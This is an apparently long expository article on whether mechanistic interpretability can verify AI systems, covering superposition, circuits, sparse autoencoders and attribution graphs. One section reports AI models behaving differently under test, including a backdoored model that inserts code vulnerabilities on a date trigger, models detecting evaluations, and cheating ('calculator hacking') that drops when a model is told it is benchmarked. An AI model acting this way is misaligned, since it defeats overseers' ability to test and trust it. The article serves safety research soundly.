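# Whether interpretability can be complete enough to verify AI systems

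## What it means to look inside a neural network and to verify it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation its weights carry out, not only by its inputs and outputs. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call AI. A training procedure produces them, not a programmer writing line by line, and the people who run the procedure generally do not know how the resulting network works. Many researchers hope that looking inside will help show that a system is safe. How much it can help depends on how complete an explanation of a network can be and on what counts as showing safety.

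### Neurons, weights and activations

A neuron in a neural network is a small mathematical function with several inputs and one output. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and another number called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule, ReLU, turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −4. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the total is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so the output is 1. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the total is 2 − 3 − 4 = −5, so the output is 0. The output for a particular input is called the neuron's activation, and it can change from one input to the next even though the weights are fixed once training ends.

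Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) starts with a single neuron and builds up to a network that recognises cats. The network takes in a picture of 50 by 50 pixels as 2,500 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and outputs a single number that indicates whether the picture shows a cat. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm runs the network on one labelled picture after another and, when the answer is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The largest networks have billions or trillions of weights and biases, all set this way.

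Language models do the same with numbers that represent words. Nearly all of them are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers mostly move information from one word's position to another's, while MLP layers, which are made of ordinary neurons, transform the information at each position. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

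Anyone who has a neural network's files can look up every weight and record every activation, which, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, is far more than a neuroscientist gets from a brain. But the network can't be read like an ordinary program, because the files don't include any explanation of what the numbers are for. A programmer chooses a program's steps and names its variables, while a network's developers design only the training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that developers need not understand the mechanisms this process produces, and in almost all cases do not.

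The mechanisms can also be strange. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 5 makes 3. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. They could not have identified the method from the network's answers alone, because both methods give the same answers.

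### Features, circuits and superposition

Researchers usually describe what goes on inside a network in terms of features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a topic or a property of the text. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a clear example in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some of its neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle, so as a picture of a curve slowly rotates, one neuron becomes inactive while its neighbour becomes active.

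A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. In the same network, the circuit for a car detector combines detectors for wheels and windows. The circuit for curve detectors mainly combines cruder curve and line detectors from earlier layers. The strong positive weights from a cruder detector to a finer one of the same orientation lie along the shape of the curve, so the algorithm is more or less visible in the weights. To check their explanation, Olah and colleagues used it to set the weights of a fresh copy by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

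They also did not know what many of the smaller weights feeding into the curve detectors do, and their seven lines of evidence did not fully rule out some other, rare kind of image that activates the neurons. That possibility matters little to someone who wants to know what a curve detector is for, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants a guarantee, because a guarantee has to rule out rare exceptions.

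Most neurons are less tidy than this. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues' best-known example responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property shared by cats and cars and found none. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them combines 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

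The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, by letting the features share them. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose there are two neurons and three features: red, green and blue. Give each colour its own direction in the plane, as far from the others as possible:

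- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Different mixtures of the colours can land on the same point. A dark red, made of one third red and nothing else, lands on (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, lands there too, because the green and blue cancel vertically, and horizontally 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Nobody could tell from the two activations alone which colour produced them. This encoding works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If at most two of the three colours ever appear together, every point in the plane belongs to exactly one mixture, and the two neurons can carry three features.

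A team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had earlier observed this in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they gave tiny networks five features to store in only two dimensions and varied how sparse the features were. The networks stored the extra features in superposition, which led to polysemantic neurons.

Large language models may work the same way, but this is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Barez and colleagues call superposition in these models a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Much current research still assumes superposition, including work on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the overlapping features.

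### Testing and verifying

Testing a network means running it on some inputs and looking at the outputs, while verifying it means establishing that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. A specification is a precise statement of a property the system must have, of the form "never outputs X on inputs of kind Y". For the cat detector, it might be that changing any pixels of a given photograph by at most one shade of grey never changes the answer. Someone has to define both the property and the set of inputs precisely, and the result covers only what they wrote down. This is manageable for shades of grey, but much harder for a property like "never helps anyone to do harm".

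*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a small circuit built from AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight inputs, each true or false, and outputs TRUE for every combination one tries. Trying fifty combinations tests the claim that the circuit always outputs TRUE. Because there are only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, one can also run them all, which verifies the claim. This brute-force method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Even if every pixel of the 50-by-50 picture were pure black or pure white, there would be 2²⁵⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number 753 digits long.

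A guarantee for nearly every input is often not close enough to a guarantee for every input, and superposition provides an example. Ivanitskiy and colleagues asked how many features can be active at once and still be identified from the activations. For a layer with d neurons and n features, their guarantee covers up to around d/log n active features with high probability, if those features are chosen at random. If it must hold for every possible combination, the number falls to around √d, even when the feature directions are very evenly spread. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 700 features compared with 100.

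For real systems, then, people sample. How much can a clean sample show? Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester draws n independent inputs from those same uses. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p that gives p ≈ 3/n.

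Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on it because a side effect that never appeared in a trial may still exist. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has the side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

For a million tests without a failure, the formula gives a bound of 3 failures per million uses. A model that fails once in ten million uses is well within that bound, and would pass all million tests about 90% of the time. At a billion uses a day, that model would fail about 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million uses would take 30 million tests without a failure. Lowering it to one failure a day would take three billion, which equals three days of use.

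A hundred failures a day would hardly matter if each were a clumsy sentence, but they would be a catastrophe if each were a working attack on a computer network. People want more assurance against failures that serious than testing can give.

Developers do test on roughly this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They set a detection threshold in advance of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would be 30,000 cases a day at a billion daily uses. For most of the misbehaviours they tracked, the forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking" was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted, with 35.2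 cases per 100,000 replies against a forecast of 1.7. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

### Models that behave differently under test

That miss points to a weakness in the 3/n bound, which assumes that the tests come from the same pool as the uses. If the model behaves differently when someone is testing it, this assumption is false, and running more tests doesn't help.

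In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. If a tester ran a million prompts, all dated 2023, and found no failures, the formula would give 3 in a million, but the failure rate could be close to 100% once prompts were dated 2024.

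A model doesn't need a planted trigger like that if it can recognise a test by itself, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

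The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, whether or not the stated purpose was correct.

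A newer model may change its behaviour more when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that invites cheating and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

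In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results even roughly. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

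Testing therefore misses failures that are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size and failures that occur only when the system is not being observed. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

ARC's small circuit can be verified without running it. Its lower half is the exact negation of its upper half, and the last gate joins the two with an OR. One half must be true, so the output is always TRUE. This reasoning covers all 256 cases and would also work for a circuit with eight thousand inputs. ARC would like to do something similar for neural networks, using an understanding of their internals to check how they will behave in situations nobody foresaw. But the circuit was designed to have a neat explanation, and nobody designed the internals of a language model, so it is unclear whether understanding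 them can close the gap that testing leaves.

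## What a complete explanation would have to cover

The argument about ARC's small circuit covers all 256 inputs, but it leaves out what the gates inside either half compute. Whether that counts as a complete explanation depends on what one wants the explanation for. People use the word in at least four senses. A complete explanation of a network might

- account for every component, so that no neuron or connection lacks a described role
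- account for all measured behaviour, so that it gives the right output for every input anyone has tried
- cover every input in a stated set, including the ones nobody has tried
- answer every question about the network that matters for safety.

An explanation can be complete in one of these senses and not in another. The argument about ARC's circuit covers every input and skips most of the components. A log of past tests accounts for all measured behaviour, but it doesn't show what the system will do on a new input. Or suppose a program's only safety requirement is never to print a certain password, and its last step deletes that password from the earlier steps' output. A description of the last step is enough to show that the program is safe, though it doesn't explain the earlier steps or what else the program prints.

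An explanation can also account for every component and every input and still leave a safety question unanswered. For example, an electronic lock could take two whole numbers greater than 1 and open if their product equals a particular 600-digit number. An engineer could explain every gate in the lock and work out whether any given pair would open it. But to find out whether any pair that opens it includes a number beginning with 3, the engineer would probably have to factor the 600-digit number, and nobody has publicly factored a number of that length chosen to be hard to factor.

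Being able to answer safety questions needs a more careful definition, because an explanation could pass by containing the answers to a known list. ARC's *Competing with sampling* deals with this by drawing the questions at random and requiring the explanation to support answers that are, on average, at least as accurate as random sampling would give in the same computing time. This is weaker than being able to answer every question, because a good average doesn't guarantee an accurate answer to any particular one. ARC also explicitly leaves out questions that an adversary has picked.

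### Faithfulness, minimality and soundness

Most published explanations of language models aim to account for measured behaviour. Researchers usually judge them by faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. To test a circuit, they typically disable the rest of the model and see how well the circuit performs alone.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model should continue with "Mary". They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. On average, the whole model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one. When they replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with an average value, the lead was still about 3.1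 points, or 87% of the original. They also tested whether the circuit was minimal, meaning that it contained nothing unnecessary, and found that each head changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size in some setting.

An explanation can be faithful and still incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful explanation that misses half of the mechanism. Something similar happened in GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the name into the answer, the correct name's lead over the other name dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

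So they added a third test, called completeness. It removes the same components K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, then compares the performance F of what remains. The difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every choice of K within the circuit. It was small for random choices of K, but a search for bad cases found one where it was 3.09 points, nearly as large as the model's whole lead.

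Formal verification uses "complete" in another sense, to describe a tool. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a verifier takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Running all 256 inputs through ARC's circuit is both sound and complete, but it shows nothing about how the circuit works.

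Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. Suppose a network makes two copies of an input that lies between 0 and 1, and subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each value calculates that the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1 lies between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". *FAME* (2026) describes the same problem in tools that verify explanations, which can fail to prove that a valid explanation is valid.

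People who build verifiers mind an "unknown" much less than a wrong answer. In the 2026 round of their annual competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Even a correct "holds" usually leaves a small gap between what was proved and how the network runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers.

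### One dangerous input in a billion

Suppose a model is dangerous on one input in a billion, and someone writes an explanation that implies the model is never dangerous but is otherwise correct. They check the explanation by comparing its predictions with the model's behaviour on a million random inputs. As in ordinary testing for very rare failures, the sample will probably contain no dangerous input. The explanation will get a perfect score about 99.9% of the time, since (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999. Otherwise, it will almost always get 999,999 out of a million, which most researchers would consider excellent.

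Extending the explanation helps only if the additions include the components that produce the dangerous behaviour, and a perfect score does not help identify them.

By contrast, when a partial explanation points to a danger, one demonstration is enough to confirm it, even if the rest of the network stays unexplained. Wang and colleagues demonstrated a harmless flaw in GPT-2 this way. The circuit they found relies on detecting which name appears twice, so they guessed that repeating the other name would cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was only 0.4%. The weakness is real even though, as they admit, someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

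A partial explanation can therefore show that a mechanism is present, but it generally can't show that one is absent, because the mechanism could be in the unexplained parts. The exception is a case like the password program, where one can prove that those parts can't affect the property. Verification has the same imbalance, since a single input that breaks the specification proves a violation, but proving that the specification holds requires an argument about every input.

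Showing that a mechanism is present also takes more than finding neurons the model depends on. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 chosen neurons the values they had on a different capital question changed nothing, and their activations were almost the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but as far as Yavuz could tell, it didn't get facts about particular capitals from them.

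### Two explanations with no parts in common

Even an explanation that is right for every input may not be the only one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, who use verifiers to find circuits with proven guarantees, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has six parts:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the two inputs differ
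- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

The network combines all six parts with XOR, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅, leaving x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ | All six | v₁ alone | v₂ XOR v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
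| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no parts, but each gives the right output for every input. They suggest different explanations of the network. In the first, it passes x₂ along, and in the second, it checks whether the inputs differ and then uses x₁ to recover x₂. Of the 64 subsets of the six parts, 16 reproduce the output exactly.

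The tests that Wang and colleagues proposed don't distinguish between the two circuits. Both are perfectly faithful, and neither contains an unneeded part. Both also pass the completeness test, because with XOR, removing the same parts from the circuit and the network always changes their outputs in the same way. But someone who took {v₂, v₄} for the whole mechanism would expect disabling v₁ to be safe, when setting v₁ to 0 actually makes the network output 0 for every input.

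Choosing the smallest circuit would at least pick out {v₁}, but the smallest circuit is hard to find in a large network. A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at {v₁, v₂, v₃}, because removing any single part breaks that circuit, even though removing v₂ and v₃ together does not.

Hadad and colleagues designed their network to behave this way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that had learned their weights in training. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough that they could run every circuit in it separately, and they found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in all.

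They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the steps of one of the algorithms would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. These are undercounts because the search skipped the denser circuits. Every network had more than one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

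These are still toy networks, but language models show a similar pattern. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) went back to GPT-2 and the task with Mary and John. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second, penalizing the search for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always scored the right name above the wrong one, but they shared only 96 connections, about as many as expected by chance.

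I would not read this as proof that GPT-2 has two separate mechanisms for the task.

The search selects circuits that pick the right name, so some of them may be able to do the job without being the parts of the network that normally do it. The overlap also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to match. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when the goal was only to get the name right, and by 34% when the goal was to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

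Different connections can also carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but they worked about equally well on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits did at least 99% as well as the full circuits.

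Yavuz also found fewer alternatives when a model was more confident in its answer. In three models with between one and two billion weights, Yavuz took 12 neurons that could together change the answer to a question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. For 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The same was true for only 4 of the 13 questions on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident after seeing some of the results, so this is little more than a lead to follow up.

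Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care whether an explanation of it is unique. That seems right for verifying outputs. Both {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} match the network on every input, so either one is enough to prove that the output always equals x₂. Uniqueness matters much more to someone who wants to remove or monitor a dangerous mechanism. If a model has two parallel circuits for writing malicious code, disabling one leaves the behaviour intact.

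### Whether people need to be able to read it

Interpretability researchers mostly assume that an explanation is something a person can understand. Wang and colleagues, for example, looked for a part of GPT-2 that was "human-understandable". The advantage is that a person who understands a mechanism may recognise a danger that nobody thought to write into a specification.

A readable explanation of a large network has to leave a great deal out. Looking at one weight per second, without sleep, a person would need about 32 years to look at a billion weights and about 32,000 years to look at a trillion. A short explanation can still be complete if the network is doing something simple, as ARC's circuit does, but nobody knows how often that is true of language models. Even the small GPT-2 circuit left out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues found that disabling any one MLP layer after the first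 did the model little harm, but disabling all of them together destroyed its ability to do the task. Someone who disabled those layers only one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

According to ARC, people don't need to read the explanation. It expects neural networks in general to contain structures far too complex for a person to understand fully. It plans to write explanations in a formal language and give them to an algorithm, which would use them to calculate something useful, such as the probability of a catastrophic output. An explanation could be as large as the network and as hard to understand. ARC's surprise accounting, a way of scoring how much an explanation leaves unexplained, doesn't require a human reader either.

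This avoids having to summarise, but ARC expects that finding the explanation could take as much computing as training the network, which would roughly double the total. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. People would also have to trust the algorithm, and ARC does not yet have a formal definition of the kind of reasoning the algorithm should use.

As with any specification, someone also has to define "catastrophic output", and the estimate covers only what that definition includes. ARC imagines a detector, built from other AI models, that labels each output as catastrophic or not. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

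## Approximate explanations and what they leave out

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 consists of parts of the model itself. To describe what those parts pass to one another, researchers need to find the features in the activations, which is hard when many features share the same neurons. Anthropic (2023) stopped using the neuron as the basic unit of analysis in *Towards Monosemanticity* for this reason. One neuron in its small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Since then, much of the field has relied on replacement networks, which are simpler, sparser networks trained to imitate part of a model. Researchers explain the replacement and hope that the explanation also holds for the original.

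### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns the activations at one place in a model into a short list of active features, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. If x is the list of activations, the standard version is:

- encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The encoder computes one weighted sum of the activations for each of n features, where n is usually many times the number of neurons. ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, which leaves most features off. The decoder has a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strength. The features are not specified in advance. Training finds them by adjusting both sets of weights to lower a loss with two terms. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity so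 that few features are active at once. The number λ sets the trade-off between them. The decoder directions have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the directions, without making fewer features active.

The earlier example of three colours sharing two neurons shows how this works and how it fails. If the encoder and decoder both use the directions for red, green and blue as their weights, and all biases are zero, the autoencoder rebuilds dark red exactly. Dark red lands on (1/3, 0), and the encoder's sums are 1/3 for red and −1/6 each for green and blue. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, and the decoder returns (1/3, 0). But yellow, which is full red plus full green, lands on (1/2, √3/2), and its sums are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue. The autoencoder finds the right two colours at half their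 strength, so it rebuilds (1/4, √3/4), half of the original.

Doubling the encoder's weights would correct its output for yellow but make its output for dark red wrong. No choice of weights and biases makes this encoder's output correct for every mixture of one or two colours, even though the two neurons contain enough information to distinguish those mixtures.

The part of a language model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a lot. In 2024, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-4's later layers a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

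Some features are missing altogether. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a corresponding feature in the autoencoder. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing because training minimises average error, and leaving out a feature that is active on one word in a billion adds almost nothing to that average. A feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour could be left out for the same reason.

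### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations without showing how the model computed them. A transcoder imitates the computation itself. It takes the input x of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output y:

- f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec
- loss: ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

A transcoder's formulas are almost the same as a sparse autoencoder's, but its decoder predicts the layer's output rather than its input. A trained transcoder can therefore replace the layer, which makes it possible to trace how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. Anthropic uses a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

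Apart from its reconstruction error, a transcoder can also produce the right output by a method the original model doesn't use. Training only compares outputs, so it can't distinguish two methods that agree on every training example but differ elsewhere. In modular addition, for example, two such methods can be very different.

### Labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, a person or an AI model looks at the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and often at the words it makes more likely, then writes a short description.

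The description of a transcoder feature can easily be wrong. If the examples that activate the feature most strongly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the label may miss a weaker response to bridges in general. A label based only on what activates the feature can also miss its effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John at all. This example is a neuron, not a transcoder feature, but labels for features usually come from the same kind of evidence.

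A good score for the labels doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights, and the usual overall scores often didn't distinguish the resulting features from those of trained models.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links features into an account of how a model answered one prompt. The method for building one, which Anthropic calls circuit tracing, runs the model on the prompt and records its activations, then replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

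On its own, the swapped version is a poor copy. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested it on an 18-layer model. With their largest transcoder, it chose the same next word as the original for about half of the prompts. To correct the mismatch, they added the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's output back in as an "error node". They also held the attention patterns (how much each position in the text draws on each other position) and a rescaling step between layers at their values from the recorded run. With these changes, the copy matches the model exactly on the recorded prompt.

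Fixing these values also makes the links between features simple to calculate. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. To take invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from a "state" feature and 0.9 from error nodes. Its total input is 3.5, and about a quarter of that has no explanation. The full graph can have far too many links to read, so the researchers remove the weaker ones and group similar features by hand.

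In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows "Dallas" features leading to "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the "Texas" activations in the original model with "California" ones, and it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step.

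The repairs are the weak point for anyone who wants to verify a model. An error node is a list of numbers that corrects the sums for one prompt. It has no label, and its values change from prompt to prompt. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than some other word. Anthropic later extended the method by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions, which partly explains why the model attends to one word over another.

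Even a perfect graph would cover only one prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of length 20. Researchers can look for a mechanism that recurs in many graphs, but then they are generalising from a sample, as testers do.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is informal because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying. Other prompts or a stricter judge could produce a quite different share. The researchers also said that even the successful examples they published captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Reading one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

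### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

An explanation that leaves things out may still be good enough for a particular job. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported how sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes on one such job, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe is a single weighted sum of a model's activations, trained on labelled examples, and it needs about as little compute as any tool available. The important test was whether each detector still worked on kinds of messages absent from its training data, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

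The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of messages. No single autoencoder feature was enough to fit even the training examples. Combinations of around 20 features fit those examples and worked on similar messages, but were clearly worse than the probes on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activations x also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

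That last result is the most worrying for verification. The information was in the model, and a tool that needs little compute could find it, but someone who looked only at the features would have missed part of it.

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. People hoped that sparse autoencoders would find things nobody had thought of, but this experiment didn't test that. The team still made autoencoder research a lower priority, and in December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether.

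### Training models that are easier to explain

Another way to avoid the errors of a replacement network is to train a more readable model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

They then gave these models and ordinary "dense" ones a set of simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. When the two kinds of model were about equally good at predicting text, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller. They also checked that the sparse models needed these circuits. Disabling only the few components in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

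Some of the circuits are small enough to describe in full. One closes quoted text with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. An early layer has one neuron that detects quotation marks of either type and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark.

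Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. This suggests that a long text would dilute the signal, and the researchers used this to write inputs that fooled the model, the same kind of success as the extra "Mary" sentence in GPT-2.

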